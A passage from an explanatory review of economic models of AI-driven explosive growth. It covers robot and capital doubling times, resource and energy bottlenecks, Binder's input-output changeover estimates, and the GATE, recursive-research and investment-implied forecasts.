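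The other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as well would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But its price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If manufacturers normally spread a factory's cost over ten years, and robots had to double in one, each robot's share of that cost would be ten times as large. Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years to account for this and for the expense of building quickly. They then lower it to about a year or less, because AI would do the design and management that the current price includes. Elsewhere in the same appendix, they put the doubling time at "a few years".

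The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first method is in effect a one-sector version of his calculation, and Davidson and Hadshar thank him for suggesting it. Their allowance for better management is also more generous than his. Binder cites official data in which a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and assumes AI could close only about a third of that gap.

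Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up after that. If robots become twice as easy to make, their number can grow twice as fast. They estimate that production has to double about three times to halve costs across the economy, and they expect between one and five doublings for robots.

If the robot stock's growth rate doubles with every three doublings of the stock, the exponent B in Roodman's law is one-third. Starting from a doubling time of one year, the model then reaches a finite-time singularity after 4.3 years. This falls to 1.4 years if the growth rate doubles with every doubling of the stock, and rises to 7.2 years if it takes five doublings. Physical limits would slow growth before the singularity. Davidson and Hadshar use fruit flies and rats as rough guides to how fast complex things can reproduce, and suggest that the robot stock could eventually double in days or weeks.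 They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, about a billion times as many as manufacturers had built.

Experience curves are a shaky basis for this acceleration. In the wartime data that Lafond and colleagues studied, experience accounted for only about half of the fall in costs. If that were true of robots, costs would take six doublings to halve, and the singularity would come after 8.7 years. A more basic problem is that American costs have fallen enormously since 1947 largely because firms saved labour, while the self-reproduction rate went down. Growth in an automated economy would speed up only if experience reduced the amount of capital needed to make more capital. Davidson and Hadshar note that factories or infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots and hold back the rest.

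### Ore and oil

An economy that doubles every 1.2 years grows tenfold in four years, so it would soon have to mine poorer deposits. Copper is the most important case among the major metals. The grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Binder assumes that halving the grade doubles the capital needed per tonne of copper, because miners have to process twice as much rock. An economy ten times as large would be mining ore with a grade of about 0.15%, which takes 3.3 times as much capital per tonne of copper as today's ore.

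Even so, if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining all needed five times as much capital, the emergency rate would fall only from 0.788 to 0.780, because these mines are a tiny part of the economy. The greater danger is a sudden jump in the energy needed for extraction. At ore grades below about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. On these estimates, the economy would be approaching that point after little more than three doublings. Firms could replace much of the copper with aluminium, which is far more plentiful. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

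Oil would run short sooner. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and that companies could still recover about 1,500 billion with current technology. A fivefold increase would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Natural gas would last longer, and coal much longer, but burning so much of either would severely damage the climate.

The alternatives need more capital for each unit of energy. The table gives the emergency rate for different energy supplies. These rates account for the cost of robots and computing but not for building delays.

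| Energy supply | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|
| Today's mix, mainly fossil fuels | 0.79 |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times as much capital | 0.58 |
| Nuclear power at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 |
| Solar power with four hours of batteries, at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 |
| Solar power with four hours of batteries, at 2023 costs | 0.37 |

All the alternatives are well below the 0.70 in the summary of Part 1. Binder reached that figure by doubling the capital needed for mining and fossil fuels, which he also meant to cover the switch to renewable energy. His own table suggests this is too little. An economy that had moved to nuclear power, or to solar power with batteries, would take 1.4 to 1.9 years to double, even without counting building delays. In his later article, Binder also puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than one.

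### Solar power after dark

A reader of the series objected that four hours of batteries would not keep factories running through the night, and Binder agreed. More storage would require more capital, so the figures for solar power are probably too high for an economy that has to run around the clock.

Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines energy in more detail. It calculates how long each sector's capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything it needs from other sectors. Machine tool makers take about a month, while a power sector built from today's large solar farms takes about 1.6 years. The economy cannot keep growing faster than its power supply, so power becomes the main bottleneck. With the leaner methods of Part 3 and no building delays, the economy grows at a rate of 1.15 a year on its present energy supply but only 0.48 on solar power.

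Binder thinks future designs could remove this bottleneck. Solar panels today are heavy partly because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years. A system designed to last one year, with storage and power lines 1,000 kilometres long, might take about 10 days to generate the energy used to make it. Allowing for factories and delays, it could double about every 16 days. That figure is a limit for the energy system alone, not an estimate for the whole economy. The design requires a new kind of solar cell, the perovskite tandem, which nobody yet makes on a large scale. Binder worked out the design with Claude's help, and no one has built anything like it.

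### Chips and the price of a robot worker

Another reader suggested that the most advanced computer chips might be the main bottleneck, because doubling their production every year would be hard with current technology. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a larger chip industry could compensate for long lead times. But he said he had not investigated this in detail, and that the bottleneck might be hidden inside a broader sector.

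The capital figures cover only broad industries, so Binder's model gives a chip plant the average capital needs of all computer and electronics makers. Chip plants are among the most expensive factories in the world, so the model probably understates their capital needs. It also describes American factories in 2017 rather than the leading Asian chip makers today. In Part 4, Binder accepts that chips, robots and other complex machines might limit growth more than energy does, and that their long supply chains make them harder to analyse.

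The cost of replacing a worker is also very uncertain. If robots and computing both cost ten times Binder's central estimate, the emergency rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46. That is a modest drop for such a large change, but the error could be larger, since Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing power spans a factor of 10,000. As a rough extrapolation, growth would fall below 10% a year if both cost a hundred times the central estimate. Binder agrees that needing a thousand times as much computing could slow growth greatly, though he expects the cost to fall quickly.

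Binder's central estimate also assumes a future price of $30,000 per robot. Humanoid robots currently cost up to a few hundred thousand dollars, though he considers anything below $100,000 plausible with mass production. The comparison with cars, which have similar parts, makes such prices believable, but it provides little evidence about how well the robots would work or how long they would last.

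### Jobs that machines cannot do

All these calculations assume that machines can do every job industry needs. Binder's rate is the physical maximum for a given set of methods, and better technology could raise it. It is not a forecast, because it doesn't account for whether anyone will build capable enough robots or whether governments will let them spread. Vasco Grilo (2026), in a comment introducing *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder has shown an industrial explosion is possible, but thinks the work provides very little evidence about how likely one is.

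Binder argues that suitable robot bodies already exist in part but lack control. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through machines, which shows that a well-controlled machine can do skilled physical work. But companies used such machines mainly where people couldn't go, so their record doesn't show that robots could do thousands of ordinary jobs cheaply.

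Jones and Tonetti expect the remaining human tasks to hold back growth for decades. Binder replies that many of the tasks that might always need people, such as singing or looking after children, have no role in making machines, so they would not slow the growth of physical output. This is a good answer for physical output but a weaker one for GDP, because such services could come to make up most of spending.

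For tasks that industry does need but machines cannot yet do, Binder argues that workers could move over from automated jobs. If one task in 20 still required people, production could grow 20-fold before running out of workers, provided the displaced workers could do the remaining jobs. At a doubling time of 1.2 years, that would take a little over five years. If one task in four required people, production could grow only fourfold, in about two and a half years. Binder expects AI to have taken over the last tasks by the time workers ran short, but the input-output tables do not show how long automating those tasks would take.

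## Input-output calculations: how long the changeover from today's economy would take

Even if machines could do every job tomorrow, the American economy couldn't immediately start doubling every year or so, because it makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates how long the changeover would take, first with a very simple model and then sector by sector.

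### A small sector that feeds itself

Suppose investors use part of each year's output to build an automated sector, in which robots make factories and more robots. The sector reinvests everything it produces, so by itself its capital, K, would grow at its self-reproduction rate, g. The old economy's output, Y, stays constant, and a fraction f of it goes into the new sector each year:

change in K per year = gK + fY

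If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after t years is:

K(t) = (fY/g)·(e^(gt) − 1)

(Differentiating this gives fY·e^(gt), which equals gK + fY, as it should.) If a unit of yearly output needs k units of capital, the new sector produces as much as the old economy once K reaches kY. Total output has then doubled, which takes:

T = (1/g)·ln(1 + gk/f) years

About 13% of American GDP goes into new buildings, equipment and housing. Binder treats this as roughly the highest possible f, because the rest of the economy makes consumer goods and services that an automated sector could not use. With g at 0.6 and k at 3, which is close to the American ratio of capital to output, T is 4.5 years. If investors put in only 0.1% of output, T is 12.5 years. These results agree with Binder's figures of about five and twelve years. The table gives T in years for other values, with k still at 3.

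| Share of output invested | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 6.8 |

Halving the investment leaves the sector with half as much capital at every date, so it needs only about one extra doubling to catch up, which takes 1.2 years when g is 0.6. Cutting investment from 13% to 0.1% is about seven halvings, so it adds about eight years. Lowering g has a larger effect because it slows every doubling.

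The ratio k = 3 doesn't quite fit the rest of the model. A sector that can grow at a rate of 0.6 a year from its own net output must produce at least 0.6 units a year for each unit of capital, but k = 3 implies only a third of a unit. Setting k to 1/g removes the inconsistency and shortens both estimates by about a year, to 3.6 and 11.5 years.

More seriously, the estimates are too short because the model lets the new sector buy whatever it needs from the old economy immediately, and assumes that a sector too small to own a steel mill can reproduce as fast as a complete economy. Testing this requires a model with separate industries.

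### Building the builders first

Binder's larger model has 71 sectors, because finding the best path with all 398 would take too long to compute. An imaginary planner decides how much of each sector's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No sector can produce more than its capacity, and total output has to cover materials, replacements, new capital and today's level of consumption. Net exports also stay the same, so any extra output has to come from domestic factories.

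A smaller example shows what the planner does. An economy has 10 workshops and 290 power stations. In a year, a workshop can build either another workshop or a power station, and nothing wears out. If the workshops build only power stations, doubling the power supply takes 29 years. If they build more workshops first, the economy has 290 workshops after 3.4 years, and these can build 290 power stations in one more year, so the first doubling takes 4.4 years. The next doubling requires 580 more power stations but takes only 1.7 years, because the economy already has 290 workshops. It spends 0.7 years doubling the workshops and a year building the power stations.

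The turnpike theorem, which Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow set out in 1958, generalises this. Over a long enough period, the best plan is to move quickly to the fastest-growing mix of goods, stay near it, and switch only towards the end to the goods people finally want. A driver on a long journey similarly goes out of the way to use a motorway. Early decisions under this plan therefore hardly depend on the final goal.

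Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly energy, because all production uses energy and this sector expands more slowly than the others that matter for growth. It expands slowly because energy supply is already large and needs a lot of capital. Output of machinery and primary metals doubles within months, because the economy makes very little of them compared with what fast growth requires. The table shows how many years energy output takes to reach each level if new capital comes into use immediately.

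| | Double | Fourfold | Eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour free, current hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| With the cost of robots and computing, current hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| With the same costs, emergency operation | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

At current hours, the second doubling takes 1.9 years and the third 1.5. The third is close to the 1.3 years that this version of the model gives for an economy already at its fastest-growing mix.

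Robots add little to the changeover time. In the emergency case, their number rises from almost none to 20 million around the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder compares this with a study of robot parts by the research group Epoch AI, which considered production of 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year plausible by 2030 if demand surged. The study makes the early numbers believable but provides little evidence about the later ones.

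Scrapping old capital doesn't help much either. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, much of it in housing, shops, offices and hospitals. People still need most of these buildings, and spare houses are of little use for building factories. Even if the planner could recover an unrealistically large part of this capital's value, energy output would double only a few months sooner.

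### Construction and saving

A half-year wait for new capital delays the first doubling by much more than half a year. Under emergency operation, the time to that doubling rises from 2.4 to 4.1 years. The waits add up because the economy has to build machines, use them to build more machines, and then use those to build power stations, with each round waiting for the previous one.

The planner also saves far more than any real economy would. With consumption held at its present level, saving passes 60% of output by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. Binder accepts that people would not go without any increase in consumption for that long, so he also limits saving to a fixed share of output. The table gives the years until energy output doubles and quadruples under emergency operation.

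| Limit on saving | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4, then 3.8 | 4.1, then 6.0 | 5.6, then 7.8 |
| 50% of output | 2.6, then 4.5 | 4.3, then 6.6 | 5.8, then 8.4 |
| 30% of output | 3.8, then 6.6 | 5.3, then 8.5 | 6.7, then more than 10 |

Raising the saving rate above about 70% brings no further gain, because the industries that make capital goods cannot expand any faster. In Binder's simulations, saving rates of 60 to 80% reduce consumption at first, but within a few years consumption is higher than it would be under low saving rates, because the economy has grown so much more.

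Binder concludes that the first doubling would take roughly four to five years across the most plausible combinations, but that requires more saving than Americans do today. He describes 30% as roughly the current gross saving rate, but he also puts private investment at 18% of GDP, and he writes in his later article that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. With saving at 20% and no delays, the first doubling takes a little under six years. A half-year delay adds about a year and a half in the cases above, so seven years seems more likely at present saving rates. Keeping today's operating hours would lengthen the doubling further.

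Saving might well rise if returns on investment were so high. Binder doesn't try to predict it, because a military race could raise it a great deal, while attractive new consumer goods or fear of a catastrophe could lower it.

### Firms, voters and gradual automation

Binder's count begins when machines can already do every job. Investors might take time to respond, and the first automated building projects would probably be slow. If some essential tasks still needed people for decades, as Jones and Tonetti expect, growth would accelerate much more gradually. But an economy that had already begun to automate would have a head start. In the earlier example, the first doubling takes 4.4 years with 10 workshops but 3.0 years with 40.

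Davidson and Hadshar expect an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers, which they argue could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. This is hard to reconcile with Binder's results, in which the planner takes almost five years to raise energy output eightfold, even with full automation, emergency operation and no building delays. Human workers could raise output faster only if AI helped them get far more out of existing equipment, or build new equipment with much less capital.

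Binder argues that slow adoption matters little, because a few years are small compared with the uncertainty over whether AI able to do all cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This is a reasonable argument about when growth will take off but a less convincing one about how fast, because four years of slow adoption would roughly double the length of the changeover.

A real economy also has no planner, so investors would have to outbid everyone else for machinery and building workers. Binder therefore expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, and he thinks factories might even employ more people during the boom. Higher prices would move resources into investment, but they would also make many people poorer for a time, and voters might not accept that.

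Markets might also fail to start the changeover. In a model by Caballero (2026), AI capital shifts income to owners who save a large share of it, and over time their saving lowers interest rates. An economy with a lot of capital can then sustain that level, but an economy with little capital will not reach it if investors price shares rationally. Reaching it requires a period of optimism that raises share prices and investment, and some of the effect can last after prices fall again.

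This problem should be less severe if automated capital could grow by 60% a year, because the returns would be obvious. In the simple model, investing 0.1% of output is enough to start the process. Based on American output in 2019, that would be about $20 billion a year, which a single large company could afford. But again, such a small sector probably couldn't reproduce as fast as a complete economy.

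Governments could slow construction without banning robots. If permits raised the average delay from half a year to a year, the first doubling would take about a year and a half longer. Binder thinks competition would discourage tight restrictions, since investment would move to places that allowed it. Once an economy doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival. But falling behind is a less immediate threat during the changeover, when growth is still slow.

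Holding trade fixed probably matters less for the world than for one country. The United States could grow faster by importing machine tools, but that would leave fewer for other countries. The American starting point may matter more, because a country that already made more machinery and metal for its size would be closer to the fastest-growing mix.

The assumption that methods don't change could bias the estimate in either direction. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* describes leaner methods that would roughly double g, and in the simple model this could cut a changeover from 4.5 years to 2.8. But Binder has not repeated the 71-sector calculation with those methods, and firms would need time to adopt them. The estimate could also be too short, because the calculation expands today's energy supply, which is mostly fossil fuel. Solar and nuclear power need more capital, and energy is already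 the slowest sector.

Grouping industries together also hides some shortages. The model treats machinery as a single product, so in the model a farm-equipment factory can switch to making machine tools immediately. Real factories would have to retool, and a shortage of one specialised machine could delay many projects. This is a reason to expect a slower changeover than the model gives, though it is hard to say how much slower.

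### Who would buy the output?

An economy that doubled every year or two would soon produce far more than people buy today. If consumers did not want the extra goods, firms might have no reason to keep expanding.

During the changeover, much of the extra output would be machines, buildings and power stations, bought by firms that wanted to produce more. Investment can therefore provide demand for years without a matching rise in consumer spending. But most firms invest because they expect to sell something eventually, so this only postpones the problem.

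Binder expects demand for physical goods to take a long time to satisfy. Giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would require more than ten times today's physical output, not counting new goods that cheap production made possible. He thinks an automated economy could reach that level within a decade or so, so a lack of demand should not stop the first few doublings.

People also need money to buy what they want. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes an economy in which most people have lost their income and the owners of capital already have everything they want. Firms then cut production and investment, so output falls even though automation has raised what the economy could produce. The reasoning resembles research on household debt, in which moving income from borrowers to savers reduces spending because savers spend less of each extra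 dollar. Imas also cites *Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell and colleagues, in which automation can lower output by reducing saving and thus shrinking the capital stock.

Such a fall in demand could happen early in the changeover, because it depends on who receives the income rather than on how much the economy already produces. Governments could prevent it by taxing owners and giving the money to everyone else, or by buying goods themselves.

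Rivalry could also keep investment high. Companies might invest to avoid losing their markets, and governments might invest in factories and drones to avoid military weakness, whether or not their citizens could afford more cars. For investment to fall, the owners in Imas's example would have to want neither more goods nor more power over their rivals, which seems unlikely. But if an arms race drove demand, output could grow quickly while most people gained very little.

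### How the changeover would affect growth

If Binder's premises hold, the need to accumulate capital would delay an economic takeoff by years rather than decades. In the simple model, the delay exceeds 20 years only if the self-reproduction rate is low and there is also very little initial investment.

Growth would also rise gradually. With g at 0.6 and 13% of output invested, total output in the simple model grows by 6% in the first year, then by 10%, 17%, 26% and 38% in the next four. If physical output is a fair guide to GDP, growth passes the 30% threshold for explosive growth in the fifth year. Output never doubles in a single year, because growth cannot exceed 82% a year at this value of g, so the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test. If g were 1.2, the first one-year doubling would begin after 2.5 years, shortly before the first four-year doubling was complete, and the takeoff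 would narrowly count as fast.

A smaller initial investment would make the change harder to see coming. If investors put in only 0.1% of output and g were 0.6, total output would be 7% higher after eight years, but would reach twice its original level about four and a half years later. For most of that time, orders for robots and machine tools would give much clearer warning than GDP.

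## Simulations: models calibrated to AI investment and research

Binder's calculations start from full automation. Economists and AI researchers have recently built models in which investment and research produce AI progress, and calibrated them with data on chips, algorithms and company spending.

Three of these models give very different results. In one, the world economy could be growing by more than 20% a year when AI can do less than a third of all work. In another, AI reaches a finite-time singularity within six years. In the third, technology companies' spending implies that AI could add from 5% to 58% to GDP by 2030.

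### Investment that pays for automation

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, follows the chain from spending on AI to output and back again. In outline:

effective compute = computing power × efficiency of algorithms

share of tasks AI can do = a rising function of the effective compute used for training

AI labour on those tasks = a rising function of the effective compute used to run AI systems

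output = F(labour, capital, fixed resources)

output = consumption + spending on chips and data centres + research + other investment

Labour here combines the work of people and AI systems on every task. More compute automates more tasks, which raises output, and part of the increase can fund more compute. Research also improves chips and algorithms, so each dollar buys more effective compute.

As in Binder's model of the changeover, an imaginary planner makes the decisions, here to maximise the present value of everything people will consume. Epoch used a planner to avoid guessing how competitive AI markets will be. The planner faces adjustment costs, which represent the difficulty of expanding production capacity quickly.

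Even with adjustment costs, world output in the default simulation grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, Epoch's reassessment of the model, call this forecast extremely unlikely to be right. What surprised them more was how little automation the model needed. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI can do about 50 to 70%. (These shares count the tasks AI is capable of, whether or not it actually does them.)

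GATE treats tasks as complements, with a default σ of about 0.61, so one might expect the remaining human tasks to prevent this. The table shows the limit they impose, which is the largest possible rise in effective labour at that σ if AI did unlimited work on the automated tasks.

| Share of tasks automated | Displaced workers move to other tasks | Displaced workers stop working |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold |
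| 50% | 5.8-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 70% | 21-fold | 6.4-fold |
| 90% | 345-fold | 35-fold |

Output could rise by the same multiples if capital kept up and resources didn't run short. If AI took four years to go from doing none of the tasks to doing 30% of them, the multiple in the middle column would allow output to grow 25% a year over that time.

The limit rises at x/(1 − σ), where x is the yearly automation rate from Jones and Tonetti's growth accounts. Growth of 23% a year requires an x of about 8% with GATE's σ, or about 14% if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They estimate that x has been 1.7% for American business since 1950, which would raise the limit by only a little over 4% a year even with GATE's σ.

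The pace of automation therefore matters more to the result than σ. Potlogea and Ho similarly found that much tighter bottlenecks between tasks usually did not prevent a large acceleration in the first five years. But in GATE, the pace of automation depends on an assumed relationship between compute and the tasks AI can do, and the compute required for the hardest tasks is very uncertain.

Epoch added three optional features to make the model's growth forecasts less aggressive. Under the first, AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they do too little of it. Under the second, investors are unsure how far automation can go. For example, they might see a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks. Under the third, workers whose tasks AI takes over can't move to other tasks, as in the table's last column. With all three on, growth is 12% a year, about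 the highest rate East Asian economies reached, when AI can do 40% of tasks. It still passes 30% a year around full automation.

### Far more investment than anyone makes

GATE's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. The five American firms that account for most spending on AI infrastructure invested about $0.38 trillion that year, or one sixty-fifth as much.

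Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would produce much of that value. The planner could therefore justify spending an enormous amount to bring full automation forward by even one year.

Allowing for research that benefits other firms barely changes the 2025 figure. Adding uncertainty about how far automation can go reduces it to about 15% of world output, still about 40 times what the five firms spent. Potlogea and Ho suggest other possible causes of the gap, such as fear of future taxes and regulation, the unknown cost of robots, or a habit of assuming the world will stay normal. They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they accept that investors may see something the model leaves out.

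Limited production capacity is one likely omission. The world could not have made $25 trillion worth of chips, data centres and other AI inputs in 2025 at any ordinary price. In Binder's calculations, even a perfect planner needs several years to expand the industries that make capital goods before output can rise quickly. GATE's adjustment costs are meant to cover such difficulties, so their default values are probably too low.

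### Research sectors that speed one another up

Some AI researchers instead think GATE's projections are too conservative. They think AI could rapidly improve its own software without much new hardware or economic growth. According to Potlogea and Ho, GATE can produce such rapid software progress only if the whole economy also grows by more than 1,000% a year.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors, where progress in one helps progress in the others. Better software and chips both increase the amount of AI labour, which can work on software, chips, other technology or ordinary production. Higher output also pays for more computers and research.

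Suppose the supply of AI labour rises by 1%. If AI does a share f_S of the tasks in software research, research effort there rises by f_S%. Software eventually improves by f_S·r_S%, where r_S is the ratio λ/β that measured the returns to research in the ideas loop. Hardware improves in the same way. Other research raises TFP, and therefore output, while AI labour in production raises output directly. Higher output then buys proportionally more computers. Adding up these effects gives a simplified version of the condition for a singularity:

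f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/ℓ + f_Y > 1

The subscripts stand for software research, hardware research, other research and production, and ℓ is labour's share of income. Dividing by ℓ accounts for the extra capital that a richer economy accumulates. If the sum is above 1, the original 1% of AI labour leads to more than another 1%, and each round of feedback is larger than the last. Davidson and colleagues call this explosive growth, although they test whether growth keeps accelerating, not whether it exceeds 30% a year.

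The ratios estimated for the ideas loop were about 5 for hardware and 0.32 for the whole economy. If the ratio for software is 1.2 and labour's share of income is 0.65, the four weights are 1.2 for software research, 5 for hardware research, 0.5 for other research and 1 for production. They add up to 7.7, so if AI did the same share of tasks in all four, it would need to do only 1/7.7 of them, or 13%.

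This matches the threshold that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues give in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language column about the paper. Growth rises steeply as automation approaches the threshold. They calculate that automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and that automating 13% would remove any upper limit on it. But just above the threshold, output might take many decades to diverge.

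The six-year result comes from a simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. With the weights above, the sum is 1.5, and software research accounts for 1.2 of it, so the result depends heavily on the returns to software research. If r_S were 0.6, the sum would be 0.92 and there would be no singularity. But raising AI's share of tasks in the other sectors from 5% to about 6% would bring the sum back above 1.

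Nobody knows r_S precisely enough to settle this. Researchers estimate it from periods when research effort grew fairly steadily, but full automation would raise effort abruptly. The remaining work listed in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes measuring the return to research away from steady growth and estimating the condition with economic feedback taken into account.

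### Bottlenecks inside the research loop

The 13% threshold and the six-year simulation both leave out weak links. The model combines tasks with σ equal to 1, so more AI labour keeps raising output even if people's work on the other tasks doesn't change. If AI does 13% of tasks and the amount of work on them rises 100-fold, total output rises by 82% with σ at 1 and by 15% with σ at 0.5. With σ at 0.5, even unlimited AI labour would add hardly anything more.

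Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, even though rapid automation can overcome them in their model, and they describe their result as "a statement about possibility". The six-year figure is also best read as a possibility, because it is calculated without the constraint that slows growth most in Jones and Tonetti's model.

AI labour may also be unable to do some research tasks, however much of it there is. In the simplest models, making software more efficient has the same effect as hiring more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out the odd implication that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency, or research output per unit of compute, from capability, the share of research tasks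 AI can do. If the difficult tasks are essential, a feedback loop that improves only efficiency would eventually stall.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, thinks this kind of model may still be too cautious in one respect, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. His main objection concerns the singularity itself. Like the ideas loop, these models usually make progress proportional to a power of the current level of AI, A, so a power above 1 always leads to a singularity. For any other relationship f(A), the time needed to reach infinity is:

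T = ∫ dA / f(A), from today's A to infinity

If f(A) is A^1.1, this integral is finite. If f(A) is A·ln(A), growth still accelerates forever, but the integral is infinite, so A is finite at every date and there is no singularity. With time in years, an A that starts at 2 would reach 168 after two years and 1.1 million after three. Growth would be so fast that the difference might matter little in practice before some physical limit intervened.

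A more practical constraint in Ord's paper is generation time, the time AI needs to complete one round of the feedback loop. A singularity requires this to shrink towards zero. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes 20% less time than the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into five years. But if no round can take less than about a month, because experiments and training runs take time, the loop reaches that minimum after roughly four and a half years. It then completes about one round a month, so the singularity never happens. Improvement could still be rapid, but a model without a minimum generation time will overstate how much it can accelerate.

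### What firms' spending implies

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, approach the problem from the other direction. They take what firms are spending and ask how much more productive AI must become for the spending to make sense. Their economy has an AI sector and a non-AI sector, and output in each is:

Y = z^(1−α)·K^α

Here z is the sector's productivity and α is one-third. Firms add capital until the last unit just covers its cost, so the amount they want is proportional to z.

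Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022. Assuming that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, this was enough to maintain capital of $620 billion. Counting forecasts for 2026 and estimates for 2027, the five will invest $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. If productivity rises by a factor of B and firms build the extra capital immediately, their spending in billions over the four years is:

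620 × [0.25 + (B − 1) + 3 × 0.25·B]

The first term is the cost of replacing the old equipment that wears out in the first year. The second is the cost of the extra capital, and the third is the cost of three years of wear on the larger stock. Setting the total equal to 2,452 gives a B of 2.7. More than half of the spending only replaces worn-out equipment.

Reasonable adjustments to these inputs don't change the estimate dramatically. If spending stayed at its 2026 level in 2027, B would be 2.4. If AI capital lost 15% of its value a year, B would be 2.2, and if it lost half, B would be 3.4.

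The larger uncertainty is whether firms are right about the productivity gain from AI. Wachter and Wachter state that the method identifies the gain managers believe in, which may be illusory, as it was for many builders of fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s. Firms may also overinvest because they are racing for the same customers. As a check, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each firm separately and get values from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

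This check doesn't remove the effect of the race. A firm that expects to take customers from its rivals will want more capital even if AI becomes no more productive. If each of the five expected to gain a third more business at the others' expense, the productivity gain implied by their combined spending would be about 2.0 instead of 2.7. The estimate could also be too low, because cautious managers, or firms trying to preserve a monopoly, would invest less than the technology justified.

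### From one boom to three

A 2.7-fold gain has a modest effect on GDP because the AI sector begins at about 3% of output. Wachter and Wachter therefore add a 50% chance of a further gain of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030.

| Scenario | Probability | Total productivity gain in AI sector | AI share of output | Addition to GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 25% | 2.7-fold | 8% | 5.4% |
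| Transformative | 50% | 7.2-fold | 19% | 19.7% |
| Singularity | 25% | 19.5-fold | 39% | 58.2% |

The paper's introduction puts the last scenario's addition to output at about 40%, but its abstract and detailed results give 58%. The probability-weighted average addition is about 26%. Spread over seven years, the three outcomes would add about 0.8, 2.6 and 6.8 percentage points to annual growth. The last scenario's name is misleading, because output stays finite and average growth is far below 30% a year.

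The investment data support only the first boom. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chances because 50% represents the greatest possible uncertainty. They also assumed that later booms would be as large as the first. Most of the range from 5% to 58% therefore comes from these assumptions, not from what firms have spent.

After 2030 they reduce the chance of another boom to 4% a year, a figure they infer from share prices. American shares yield about 1% in dividends. If investors require a return of 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year, and a 4% annual chance of a 2.7-fold gain produces that growth on average. In the long run, as AI comes to dominate the economy, expected growth also approaches 7%. But companies also return cash by buying back shares, which the dividend yield excludes, so this method may overstate the growth investors expect.

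### Why the results differ

The models differ first in what AI automates. In GATE, AI takes over a growing share of all work. In Davidson and colleagues' model, AI automates very little outside software research, but discoveries from that research increase the AI labour available to every other sector. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the rest of the economy gains nothing from AI, and growth comes only from the expansion of the AI sector.

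That last assumption excludes the outcomes that AI companies talk about most. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted AI systems equivalent to a country of geniuses, which Wachter and Wachter interpret as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. That is 22 times the AI sector's output after the first boom. Reaching it would take about three more booms, but the model allows at most two by 2030.

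The assumed σ also explains much of the gap. It is 0.61 between tasks in GATE and 1 in the six-year simulation. Wachter and Wachter add the AI sector's output to the rest of the economy's, which treats the two as perfect substitutes. If σ between the sectors were 0.5, a 19.5-fold gain in a sector that starts at 3% of output would raise GDP by about 3%, not 58%.

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that growth could stall if AI and physical production are complements, and say that the uncertainty about further booms covers this possibility. This argument is partly convincing. Firms care about revenue, so if they expect the price of AI services to fall, the first estimate of 2.7 already accounts for it. But the later booms are not based on spending decisions, and falling prices could make them worth much less.

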